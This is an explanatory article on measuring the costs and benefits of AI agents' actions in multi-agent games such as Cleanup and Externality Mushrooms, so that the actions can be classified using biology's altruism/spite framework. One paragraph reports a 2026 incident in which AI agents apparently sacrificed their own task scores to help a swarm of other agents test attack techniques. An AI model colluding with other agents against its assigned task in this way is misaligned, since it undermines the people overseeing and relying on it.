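# Measuring the costs and benefits of AI agents' actions to classify them as altruistic, mutually beneficial, selfish or spiteful

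## The four kinds of action and what has to be measured

Biologists classify social actions as altruistic, mutually beneficial, selfish or spiteful according to whether they raise or lower the reproductive success of the actor, who performs the action, and the recipient, who is affected by it. Researchers who train several artificial agents in one environment can classify the agents' actions the same way, using reward, the numerical score an agent earns, in place of reproductive success. To do so, they must estimate what each agent would have earned if the actor had done something else.

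*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a game called Cleanup to study cooperation among learning agents. Five agents move around a grid with an apple field and, some distance away, a body of water. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow back more slowly as waste builds up in the water, and at high levels of waste they stop growing. Agents can clear the waste but get no direct reward for doing so. In the seven-player version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, the water is a river and the cleaning action has a short range, so an agent has to leave the apple field to clean.

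Suppose one agent stops picking apples and walks to the river to clean it for a while. During the cleaning, the agent misses apples it could have picked, and nobody else has gained anything yet. Later the apples grow faster for everyone, including the agent that cleaned. Whether the cleaning was altruistic or mutually beneficial depends on how many of the extra apples that agent eats. In a made-up example, the agent misses 4 apples by making the trip, and the cleaning produces 15 extra apples before the game ends. If the agent eats 2 of those and the others eat 13, it finishes 2 apples down and the cleaning was altruistic. If it gets back to the orchard sooner and eats 6, it finishes 2 apples up and the cleaning was mutually beneficial.

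### The fourfold table

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The table began as a diagram by the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton. With very few exceptions, earlier mathematical models of natural selection did not allow for a trait that on average harms its bearer, and he wanted one that did. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) drew four cells, each combining a gain or loss to an individual with a gain or loss to its neighbours. He named only two, altruistic and selfish behaviour, and put a question mark in each because the direction of selection was not obvious. He marked the other two "selected", where everyone gains, and "counter-selected", where everyone loses. His example of altruism was a bird's alarm call, which probably makes the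 caller a little easier for a predator to notice but does much more to protect a nearby bird that had not seen the danger.

The neighbours' side of his diagram is the sum of the individual's effects on everyone else. In a five-player game, one action may help three of the others and hurt the fourth. A researcher can add up those effects or classify the action separately for each recipient, and the labels may differ.

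The cell where both sides lose has been called spite since 1970. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) recount in *Spite* that Hamilton at first thought selection could never favour such behaviour. After discussions with the theorist George Price, he showed that it could if the victim is less likely to share the actor's genes than a random member of the population. The cell where both sides gain had several names. Biologists called it cooperation, helping or mutualism, but many also used "cooperation" and "helping" for any behaviour that benefits a recipient, whether or not it is costly to the actor, and ecologists used "mutualism" for partnerships between species. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed "mutual benefit" instead in *Social semantics*.

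West and colleagues also set out two rules for filling in the signs, both of which they trace to Hamilton.

Under their first rule, effects count over the whole lifetime. A helpful act that costs the actor something now but brings back more later is mutually beneficial, even if it looked generous at the time. This includes what the biologist Robert Trivers called reciprocal altruism, where individuals take turns helping each other and one that skips its turn loses the later help. The rule also changes how some harmful acts are classified. Before pupating, larvae of the mosquito *Toxorhynchites* kill other larvae nearby without eating them. According to the list that Foster and colleagues compiled, Hamilton classified this apparent spite as selfishness, because a dead neighbour cannot eat the killer once it has become a helpless pupa. West and colleagues admit that future effects are hard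 to measure and that it is sometimes practical to describe an act by its immediate effects, but they object to using words like altruism for such descriptions.

Their other rule is to measure effects absolutely, by comparing what the actor has with what it would otherwise have had, regardless of what its companions have. In their example, two individuals each start with a fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up $x$ of its fitness to produce a benefit of $3x$, which the two share equally. If the partner does not cooperate, the cooperator ends with $1 + x/2$ and the partner with $1 + 3x/2$. Some biologists have called this "weak altruism" because the cooperator does worse than its partner. But the cooperator would have had only 1 if it had not cooperated, so the act was mutually beneficial under the absolute rule. The same distinction matters in Cleanup. An agent that spends time at the river may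 well score lower than the agents that stayed in the orchard, but we can't determine from that gap whether cleaning lowered its own score.

West and colleagues use "cooperation" only for behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant produces dung to get rid of waste, and a dung beetle benefits, but calling this cooperation seems useless. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste do not cooperate in this sense either. It would be cooperation if one of them evolved to produce more waste because a better-fed partner gives more back.

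For learning agents, whether an action meets this definition depends on how the agent was trained. If an agent learned to clean only because doing so earned it extra apples, and would have learned it just the same with nobody else in the orchard, the others benefit only incidentally, like the beetle. "Helping" is the safer word when the training history is unknown, because it covers any action that raises the recipient's reward, regardless of how it affects the actor or how the agent learned it.

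### From fitness to reward

The usual mathematical model of several agents learning side by side is the Markov game, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines roughly as follows. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which in Cleanup would be the positions of the agents and the apples and the amount of waste. Each of the $N$ agents picks an action, and together these make up the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t)$. A transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $r^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ gives agent $i$'s reward. Both functions take the whole joint action as input, so one agent can affect another's reward immediately, through the reward function, or later, by changing the state, as cleaning does.

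An agent often sees only part of the state. In the Cleanup experiments of Hughes and colleagues it sees a window of 15 by 15 cells. Its policy, $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation $o^i$. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, one complete play of the game:

$$G^i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Chance affects both the game and the agents' choices, so researchers usually use the expected return, which is the average return over many plays.

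The discount factor alone can change how an action is classified. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. The agent in the earlier example gave up 4 apples and later ate 6 extra ones, so it ended up 2 apples ahead without discounting. If the loss came at the start and the gain 100 steps later, discounting would reduce the gain to about 2.2 apples. The agent would then be 1.8 apples behind, and its action would be classified as altruistic instead of mutually beneficial.

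Applying the biologists' table to an AI agent means replacing offspring with reward, and lifetime reproductive success with return over the agent's whole run. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a formal precedent, a framework in which the fitness of a lifetime-long history is the sum of a "fitness-based" reward along it. The analogy is weakest in where the numbers come from. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that an engineer supplies an artificial agent's reward function, while an animal's motivation ultimately goes back to evolution. If an engineer gave the agent one point for every load of waste removed, cleaning could change from an act that lowers the agent's return to one that raises it, even if the agent's movements stayed the same.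 A label such as "altruistic" therefore always depends on the reward function used.

Many experiments score agents in two ways, and it is easy to use the wrong score. The task reward is what an agent earns in the game, such as apples. The training reward is the signal its learning algorithm maximises, and designers often include other agents' earnings in it. For example, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents on apples minus a penalty for earning more or less than the others. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent an artificial genotype, which is a string of numbers. They trained each agent on its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by $h$, the share of the string that the two agents have in common. They treat the agent's own payoff as its individual fitness.

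Suppose two of these agents have $h = 3/4$, and one of them can give up 1 unit of task reward to give the other 2, which is altruism. In training reward, the actor gains $-1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 2 = 0.5$ and the recipient gains $2 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = 1.25$, so the same action looks mutually beneficial. Measuring in training reward would therefore hide altruism in the very agents that were designed to sacrifice something. Costs and benefits have to be measured in task reward, while training reward helps explain why the agent acted as it did.

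### Effects and motives

In everyday speech, altruism depends on intention. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, contrasts this with biologists' focus on outcomes, which allows even microbes to be altruists. When cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a fruiting body, many die to form a stalk that holds the rest up as spores. This counts as altruism because the cells that die benefit the others at their own expense, and it doesn't require the cells to have good intentions.

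Research on artificial agents uses both kinds of definition. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent a weight $\lambda$, between $-1$ and 1, on the welfare of others. An agent with a positive weight is altruistic and one with a weight of zero is purely selfish. These labels describe what the agent values, which can differ from the effects of its actions. Suppose an agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ can take an action that raises its own payoff by 3 and lowers another agent's by 2. It values the action at $3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, so it goes ahead. The action is selfish in its effects, even though the agent cares about the other's welfare. An agent with a higher $\lambda$ could do the same harm by misjudging the consequences. An agent with no regard for others may also help the whole group by cleaning the river to get more apples for itself.

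The motive is even harder to establish for language models, because no one has written down a $\lambda$ for them. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, study whether models consider how their actions might benefit or harm other models "for their own sake", which they count as a form of altruism. They stress that their tests detect only *apparent* regard, because a model that shares resources may be serving some larger goal. They also discuss the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 attack in which, the evaluation group METR found, AI agents gave up their own task scores to test techniques for the benefit of others. This was altruistic in its effects if the others did gain and nothing later made up for the lost scores. The motive may not have been altruistic, however, because Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have regarded the whole swarm as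 their self, in which case they were not sacrificing anything for someone else.

Classifying actions by their effects requires no theory of what goes on inside the agent, but the label is a poor guide to what the agent would do in another game.

### What any measurement has to fix

"What would have happened otherwise" can mean many things, so the researcher has to make three choices before an estimate of cost and benefit has a definite value.

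One choice is the baseline, the alternative with which the action is compared. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans gives up many apples if the alternative is picking them, but none if the alternative is standing still. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, argues that a strategy counts as cooperative only in relation to the other strategies in play. Studies of Cleanup also treat cooperation as relative when they name their alternative. For example, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) compares the rewards of policies that clean and eat with those of policies that only eat.

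The researcher must also choose how long to measure costs and benefits. Hughes and colleagues define an intertemporal social dilemma partly by the condition that, over a small enough number of steps, an agent always earns most by defecting. In Cleanup, defecting means leaving others to clean the river. A measurement that stops after those few steps will record the cost of cleaning but miss most of its benefit.

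The remaining choice is how to treat the other agents' behaviour. A researcher can hold their actions fixed, let their policies respond to the changed situation, or let them keep learning from it. Du and colleagues note that in a group of learners, each agent's improvement changes the environment the others face. These options can give quite different results. If a second agent was about to clean the river but goes back to picking apples when it sees the first one there, the first agent's work has replaced the second's. The river ends up no cleaner than it would have been, and only the second agent gains.

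## Cost and benefit as the difference an action makes

The cost of an action is the return the actor could have expected without it minus the return it can expect with it. The benefit to a recipient is the same comparison the other way round. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the return that agent $k$ can expect from state $s$ onwards if the actor takes action $a$ there and every agent then follows its own policy. The effect of the action on agent $k$, measured against a baseline action $a_0$, is

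$$\Delta_k(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,a_0)$$

If agent $i$ is the actor and agent $j$ is a recipient, the cost is $c = -\Delta_i$ and the benefit is $b_j = \Delta_j$. A positive $c$ means the actor loses, and a positive $b_j$ means the recipient gains. The signs of $c$ and $b_j$ determine where the action falls in the fourfold table.

In the earlier Cleanup example, cleaning left the agent with 2 fewer apples and the others with 13 more in total. If the agent's expected return was 20 apples without cleaning and 18 with it, then $c = 2$, and the benefits add up to 13.

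The difference between actions' returns matters more than the returns themselves. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses "up" for 1 point or "down" for none, and neither choice affects what happens afterwards. The expected return from going up includes everything the agent will earn later, so it changes whenever the agent's later behaviour changes. But going up is always worth exactly 1 point more than going down, because the later earnings cancel. Pan and colleagues interpret such a difference as the causal effect of the action, using a definition that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed for experimental treatments. When there are more than two actions, it is ambiguous which one to compare with, so they compare each action with what the agent would normally do.

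Their work concerns one agent and its own reward. With several agents, a researcher applies the same subtraction to each agent's return.

### Two definitions from biology

*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) describes two ways biologists have defined cost and benefit, the counterfactual method and the regression method. The counterfactual method compares an individual's fitness when it helps with its fitness when it doesn't. The difference is the cost, and the resulting change in another individual's fitness is the benefit. This is the definition above with fitness in place of return.

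The regression method starts from data on a whole population. It fits a straight-line formula that predicts each individual's fitness from whether it helps and whether its partner helps:

$$\text{fitness} \approx \alpha + \beta_{\text{own}}\,x + \beta_{\text{partner}}\,y$$

Here $x$ is 1 for an individual that helps and 0 for one that doesn't, and $y$ is defined the same way for its partner. The cost is $-\beta_{\text{own}}$ and the benefit is $\beta_{\text{partner}}$.

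Many biologists prefer the regression method because Hamilton's rule always predicts the direction of selection correctly when costs and benefits come from a regression. The rule holds that natural selection favours a helping trait if $rb > c$, where $r$ is the genetic relatedness between actor and recipient, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $c$ is the cost to the actor. It can fail if the costs and benefits are counterfactual. In one of van Veelen's examples, each additional cooperator in a group adds less than the one before, and selection favours neither cooperators nor non-cooperators when about 47% of the population cooperates. At that point $rb - c$ should be zero, but with counterfactual costs and benefits it is 0.113.

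This advantage matters much less for labelling actions, because a researcher who wants to know what an agent's action did to the others isn't trying to predict gene frequencies. The two methods can also give the same action different labels.

### A game in which the methods disagree

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) compares the methods in a simple game. Organisms meet in pairs, and each is either a helper or a non-helper. Helping costs the helper $C$ and gives its partner $B$. If both partners help, each gets an additional $D$. This extra payoff, called synergy, makes the value of helping depend on what the partner does. In Cleanup, there would be synergy if one cleaner alone couldn't get the waste low enough for apples to grow but two could.

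Let $p$ be the share of helpers in the population. Here $r$ measures how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to have a helper as its partner. The probability of having a helper as a partner is then $p(1-r)$ for a non-helper and $r + p(1-r)$ for a helper.

With $p = r = 0.5$, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose $C = 1$, $B = 2$ and $D = 2.5$. Out of every eight organisms, the numbers and payoffs are as follows.

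| Organism | Partner | Number in eight | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper | Helper | 3 | $B - C + D = 3.5$ |
| Helper | Non-helper | 1 | $-C = -1$ |
| Non-helper | Helper | 1 | $B = 2$ |
| Non-helper | Non-helper | 3 | $0$ |

To apply the counterfactual method, Okasha and Martens pick a non-helper at random, turn it into a helper and leave its partner alone. If the partner helps, the switch raises the organism's payoff from 2 to 3.5. If the partner doesn't help, it lowers the payoff from 0 to $-1$. Only one non-helper in four has a helping partner, so the average change is $0.25 \times 1.5 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.375$. In general, the average change in the actor's payoff is

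$$-C + D\,p(1-r)$$

The regression method instead gives

$$-C + D\,\frac{r + p(1-r)}{1+r}$$

which is $-1 + 2.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in this example. The partner gains under either method, so helping is altruistic according to the counterfactual method and mutually beneficial according to the regression.

The two methods disagree because they weight the two possible switches differently. The counterfactual method weights them by how many non-helpers have each kind of partner, and here one non-helper is paired with a helper for every three paired with another non-helper. The regression weights the switch beside a helper by the chance that a helper's partner also helps, and the switch beside a non-helper by the chance that a non-helper's partner doesn't. Both chances are 0.75 in this population, so the regression weights the two switches equally and gives $(1.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$. Okasha and Martens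 point out that this is not the change that would result from switching a representative group of non-helpers.

The fitted formula also fits the payoffs poorly. For the eight organisms in the table, the best fit is $-0.31 + 0.25x + 3.25y$, which predicts that a helper with a non-helping partner earns about $-0.06$. Such a helper earns $-1$. No formula of this form can fit all four rows, because it adds the same amount for helping whatever the partner does, while in the table that amount depends on the partner.

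Okasha and Martens note that, even within the counterfactual method, turning a helper into a non-helper doesn't just reverse the effect of turning a non-helper into a helper, because helpers and non-helpers tend to have different partners. Three helpers in four have a helping partner. If a randomly chosen helper stopped helping, it would lose 1.5 with probability 0.75 and gain 1 with probability 0.25, an average loss of 0.875. Helping is therefore mutually beneficial on average for those that already help, but it would be altruistic on average for those that don't.

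This matters for any study that gives one label to a whole type of action, such as "cleaning". A single action in a single state has a definite effect. In this game, helping a partner that also helps is mutually beneficial, and helping one that doesn't is altruistic. But an average over many states depends on which states the researcher includes. States in which the agents chose to clean will usually give a different average from states in which they could have cleaned but didn't, so researchers should report which they used.

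### When the methods agree, and whether regression can be rescued

Both methods give the same cost and benefit in any population if the interaction has what van Veelen calls "generalized equal gains from switching". This means that the effect of one individual's switch to cooperation doesn't depend on what anyone else does, including the recipient. In Okasha and Martens's game, this condition is $D = 0$. They find two other cases in which both methods give the same cost for the actor. One is random pairing ($r = 0$). The other is $p = 1/(1-r)$, which is possible only when helpers are no more likely than non-helpers to be paired with helpers.

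Defenders of the regression can reply that it measures a causal effect, but in a more unusual experiment. The argument goes back to the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who wanted to measure the average effect of replacing one variant of a gene with another when the effect depends on the organism's other variant. He described this average effect both as the slope of a regression and as the result of an experiment. In 1985 the geneticist Douglas Falconer showed that the two don't generally match if the experimenter picks the genes to replace at random.

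Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, answer that Fisher had a different experiment in mind, in which the replacements leave the rules by which genes combine undisturbed. They show that the experimenter must keep the ratio $\lambda = Q^2/(PR)$ constant, where $P$, $2Q$ and $R$ are the frequencies of the three possible combinations. The average result of the replacements then equals the regression slope, provided that genes and environment are independent.

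Okasha and Martens apply the same idea to their game, with pairs of organisms in place of pairs of genes. Let $P$ be the share of pairs in which both help, $2Q$ the share in which one helps, and $R$ the share in which neither does. In the example these are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, so $\lambda = 1/9$. To keep $\lambda$ at that value, the experimenter has to switch equal numbers of non-helpers to helping in mixed pairs and in pairs without a helper, even though three-quarters of non-helpers are in pairs without a helper. The average change is then 0.25, which matches the regression.

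Okasha and Martens acknowledge that the choice of $\lambda$ is the weak point. Both $\lambda$ and $r$ measure how strongly individuals pair with their own type, but keeping one constant while helpers become more common generally changes the other. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while $r$ stays at 0.5, $\lambda$ falls from 1/9 to 3/35. If $\lambda$ stays at 1/9 instead, $r$ falls to about 0.47. Fisher gave no independent reason for preferring $\lambda$.

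The two choices agree at $p = 0.5$ but differ elsewhere. At $p = 0.75$ and $r = 0.5$, with the same payoffs, switching non-helpers in a way that keeps $\lambda$ constant changes the actor's payoff by 0.46 on average. Keeping $r$ constant gives 0.56, and picking non-helpers at random gives $-0.06$. This defence therefore gives the regression a causal meaning only for an experiment that seems to have been chosen to match it.

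Regressions have other problems as measures of what an action does. The estimated cost can depend on which other individuals the formula includes. In van Veelen's example, a formula that counts cooperative siblings may give a different cost of cooperation from one that also counts cousins. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, discusses a "hanger-on" trait that makes its bearers seek out partners with high fitness. The regression gives this trait a positive benefit because the partners of hangers-on do well, even though the trait does nothing for them. An artificial agent that tends to stand near successful apple-pickers would seem helpful for the same reason. Birch still thinks the regression version of Hamilton's rule is useful for classifying explanations of why a trait spread, as long as nobody treats its costs and benefits as direct measures of causal influence.

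Adding terms to the regression avoids part of the trouble. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) lets the formula include further terms, such as the product $xy$, which is 1 only when both partners help. With that term, a regression on the eight organisms recovers $C = 1$, $B = 2$ and $D = 2.5$ exactly. He treats a cost that changes with the make-up of the population as a sign that the formula is missing something. A reviewer of van Veelen's paper traced both approaches to the biologist David Queller, who proposed adding a term for synergy in 1985 and in 1992 redefined cost and benefit so that the original rule still held.

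Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, agrees that costs and benefits from a straight-line fit tell us little about why selection favoured a behaviour if its real effects are nonlinear. He adds that van Veelen's version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either. Its numbers describe the interaction, but they don't give helping a single label. A helper loses the recovered cost of 1 when interacting with a non-helper, but the synergy more than makes up for that loss when the other individual also helps.

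The counterfactual method is the better choice when the agents can be run in a simulator, because researchers can set the action themselves and see what changes. Regression is more attractive when there are only records of past behaviour, but its formula then has to allow for synergy.

### Several recipients and a fixed total

Adding up the effects on several recipients can hide harm to one of them. Suppose an action costs the actor 1, gives two agents 2 each and takes 3 from another. The recipients gain 1 in total, so the action is altruistic towards the group, but it is spiteful towards the agent that lost 3. Reporting each effect separately is safer because readers can still calculate the total, while they couldn't work out the separate effects from the total alone.

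Adding up the effects on others causes a more serious problem when the total reward is fixed. Whatever the actor loses, the others together must gain, so the summed method can produce only two labels, altruism when the actor loses and selfishness when it gains. With only two agents, these are the only possible labels even without summing.

Biologists have the same problem with populations that cannot grow, where each additional survivor takes another individual's place. Krupp shows in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* (2013) that counting every effect on everyone in such a population makes altruism indistinguishable from spite, and selfishness from mutual benefit. For example, an actor that gives up some fitness to help one individual by a larger amount must also be harming someone else.

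Krupp solves this by separating primary from secondary effects. Primary effects are those on the actor and the individuals it interacts with directly. Secondary effects come from the change in competition that follows, and they spread through the whole neighbourhood, which may include the actor and the direct recipients again. Krupp uses only the primary effects for classification, adding them up if there are several direct recipients. He says averaging them would work equally well, since the sign is the same.

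An example with three agents shows why this is needed. Agents X, Y and Z divide a fixed reward of 12 apples in proportion to the points they have collected. Each has 4 points, so each would get 4 apples. X can then take one of two actions.

| What X does | Points (X, Y, Z) | Apples (X, Y, Z) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither action | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Gives up 1 point so that Y gains 4 | 3, 8, 4 | 2.4, 6.4, 3.2 |
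| Gives up 2.5 points to destroy 2 of Z's | 1.5, 4, 2 | 2.4, 6.4, 3.2 |

With either action, X loses 1.6 apples, Y gains 2.4 and Z loses 0.8. A classification based only on apples would therefore give both actions the same label, and the summed method would count X's attack on Z as altruistic. The primary effects are the changes in points before the agents divide the apples. These effects make the first action altruistic, because X gives up points to help Y, and the second spiteful, because X gives up points to harm Z.

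Krupp's biological example has the same structure. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that collect iron, which its neighbours can use, and toxins that harm them. If making either substance lowers the producer's lifetime fitness, then classifying by primary effects makes releasing the iron-collecting molecules altruistic and releasing the toxins spiteful. In a population of fixed size, however, both behaviours help some individuals and harm others.

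For researchers studying artificial agents, Krupp's method is harder to apply than the definition of $\Delta_k$, which uses only returns (the apples in the example). To find the primary effects, they have to know how the game works and decide where the direct interaction ends and the competition begins. The points also amount to a second currency for costs and benefits. Woodford (2019) argues in *The many meanings of "cost" and "benefit"* that different currencies can give different and equally valid descriptions of the same behaviour. A study of a fixed-total game should therefore report the effects on reward for every agent and state separately which agents the action affected directly.

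The problem is milder in Cleanup, because the number of apples depends on the agents' actions. But agents still compete for apples that have already grown, and an action that only changes who picks them is close to the fixed-total case.

### Estimating the effects by simulation

Researchers usually can't calculate $Q_k$ exactly, so they estimate it by running the game. They save the state $s$ and start two copies of the game from it, with the actor taking action $a$ in the first and $a_0$ in the second. Both copies run until the game ends or the period the study counts is over. For each agent $k$, subtracting its return in the second copy from its return in the first gives one estimate of $\Delta_k$. A single estimate is unreliable because chance affects the returns, so researchers repeat the procedure and average the differences.

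How many pairs this takes depends on how much the differences vary. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of an agent's return after the action, $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation after the baseline, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two returns in a pair. With $M$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{M}$$

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. If the two runs have independent luck, the correlation is zero. If each return also has a standard deviation of 5, the difference has a variance of 50. With $M$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is then $\pm 1.96\sqrt{50/M}$, so reducing it to ±0.1 takes about 19,200 pairs.

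The researcher can get the same margin with far fewer pairs by using common random numbers, a technique that gives both runs the same random draws, so that apples grow in the same places unless the action changes that. If this reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 7.1 to 0.5, about 96 pairs are enough. That is an optimistic case, since the two returns would need a correlation of 0.995. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, tested a careful version of the technique on three disease models. In some applications, it reduced the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten.

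*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to train agents, and one of its test games shows why the idea is useful with many agents. Each agent sees a number between $-10$ and 10 and has to choose that number. Everyone then receives the same reward, which is minus the sum of all the agents' squared errors. Suppose one agent changes its choice and reduces its error from 3 to 0. If the other agents see the same numbers and make the same choices in both runs, everyone's reward rises by exactly 9, and the change is clearly mutually beneficial. If the others draw new numbers and choose again, random changes in their errors can easily hide the 9-point gain.

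#### Why the same seed may not be enough

A computer's random number generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Using the same seed for two runs gives them the same luck at first, but often stops doing so soon after the runs diverge.

Buffalo and colleagues use a simulated vaccine that has no effect to illustrate the problem. For each vaccinated person, the program draws a random number to decide whether the vaccine works, and it never does. Because of these extra draws, every later event gets a different number from the one it got in the run without the vaccine. Infections and recoveries then differ between the runs, even though the vaccine did nothing. In Cleanup, the same thing could happen if the program draws a number for each cell where an apple might grow, and cleaning adds one such cell.

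Researchers can fix this by tying each random number to the event that uses it. Buffalo and colleagues calculate the number from the seed and an identifier for the event, such as "apple growth, cell 12, step 340", so it doesn't depend on what the program did earlier. Klein and colleagues give each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers and move it to a new, predictable position at every time step. Researchers can partly check their program by adding some pointless random draws, as with the useless vaccine. If the results change, events are getting different random numbers than before, but identical results don't prove that the program is correct.

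Misaligned random numbers don't bias the average. Buffalo and colleagues stress that each scenario on its own still gives correct averages over many seeds. But misalignment makes the estimate less precise, and it undermines any claim about what the action did in one particular play of the game. Such a claim makes sense only if everything else in the two runs got the same random draws.

Shared luck can also make the estimate noisier. For example, an agent might bet 1 point on either red or black at a roulette wheel with no green pocket. If both bets use the same spin, one wins whenever the other loses, so the difference between their payoffs is either +2 or −2 points, with a variance of 4. With separate spins, the variance is only 2. Kim and colleagues prove that, in their training method with groups of four runs, shared luck gives a less noisy learning signal than independent luck if the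 luck that affects all actions alike has a standard deviation at least about 3.8 times that of the luck that changes how much the choice of action matters. A researcher measuring $\Delta_k$ can run a small batch with shared luck and another with independent luck to see which gives the smaller variance.

### Effects too close to zero

The four labels require each effect to be positive or negative, but chance alone will almost always make an estimate one or the other, even when the action has no effect. If the 95% interval around an estimate includes zero, the data don't show whether the effect is positive or negative, and the researcher shouldn't use the estimate to choose a label.

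An interval that includes zero can mean that the effect is small or that the estimate is imprecise. An estimated cost of $0.03 \pm 0.1$ apples shows that any cost or gain is small, while $0.03 \pm 2$ allows for a cost or gain of about 2 apples. A study can distinguish these cases by deciding in advance what size of effect would matter, say 0.2 apples. An effect is then practically zero if its whole interval lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond either limit, the effect is unresolved and the study needs more runs.

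Sometimes the sign of one effect is clear but the sign of the other isn't. If the recipient gains $3 \pm 0.5$ apples and the effect on the actor is $0.03 \pm 2$, the action certainly helps the recipient, but it could be altruistic or mutually beneficial. If the effect on the actor is practically zero, the action helps at no noticeable cost, and calling it altruistic or mutually beneficial would exaggerate the actor's cost or benefit.

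Testing more recipients raises the chance of finding an effect where there is none. If an action affects none of six recipients, there is a 26% chance that at least one of six independent 95% intervals will exclude zero. Widening each interval to about 99.2% brings the chance of any such error back to about 5%.

An average effect of zero may also result from effects that cancel out. In the game with synergy, helping raises the actor's payoff by 1.5 beside a helper and lowers it by 1 beside a non-helper. If 40% of the partners in a sample are helpers, the average effect on the actor is zero, even though every act of helping changed the actor's payoff. Splitting the sample by whether the partner helped would reveal both effects.

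## What the action is compared with

An action's label depends partly on the baseline the action is compared with. The same action can therefore get different labels under different baselines, even when the researcher knows every payoff exactly.

In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, players move around a map and eat mushrooms of four colours. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives a reward of 2 split among all five players, so each gets 0.4. A blue one gives a reward of 3 split among the other four players. An orange one gives the eater a reward of −0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25.

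The table gives the immediate effect on the eater, then the total immediate effect on the other four. The last column is for an agent that usually eats red and blue equally often, which earns it an average of 0.5 per mushroom and the others 1.5.

| Mushroom | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with eating red | Compared with half red, half blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | +1, 0 (only the eater gains) | 0, 0 (no effect) | +0.5, −1.5 (selfishness) |
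| Green | +0.4, +1.6 (mutual benefit) | −0.6, +1.6 (altruism) | −0.1, +0.1 (altruism) |
| Blue | 0, +3 (helping at no cost) | −1, +3 (altruism) | −0.5, +1.5 (altruism) |
| Orange | −0.1, 0 (only the eater loses) | −1.1, 0 (only the eater loses) | −0.6, −1.5 (spite) |

Changing the baseline shifts every row by the same amount, so it never changes which of two actions is better for anyone. Whatever the baseline, eating green leaves the eater 0.6 worse off and the others 1.6 better off than eating red. But changing the baseline can change an action's label, because the label depends on whether each effect is above or below zero.

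Eating a green mushroom can count as spite when it is compared with what the agent usually does, even though it gives every player a reward. Suppose the agent eats blue mushrooms a fraction $q$ of the time and red ones otherwise. Compared with that habit, eating green changes the eater's reward by $q - 0.6$ and the others' by $1.6 - 3q$. Both changes are negative, which makes the action spiteful, if $q$ is between about 0.53 and 0.6.

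The game's other rules would change the table too. An agent can't move for 5 steps after eating a green mushroom or for 10 steps after a blue one, while red takes no time to digest. If the agent could otherwise eat one red mushroom every 10 steps, it misses out on 0.5 while digesting a green one. Its gain of 0.4 compared with doing nothing then becomes a loss of 0.1, so eating green becomes altruistic under that baseline too.

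Regrowth mostly affects the other players. Red mushrooms have a 0.25 chance of growing back when anyone eats a mushroom of any colour. Green ones have a 0.4 chance only when someone eats green or blue, and blue ones have a 0.6 chance only when someone eats blue. Players who eat only red will eventually run out of mushrooms. Eating red can therefore be selfish even compared with doing nothing, if another player would have reached the mushroom before it spoiled. Eating orange can similarly be spiteful, because the others may have been about to eat the red mushrooms it destroys.

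Many baselines, including all three in the table, are rules for choosing an alternative action. If $b(a' \mid s)$ is the probability that the rule picks action $a'$ in state $s$, the effect on agent $k$ is

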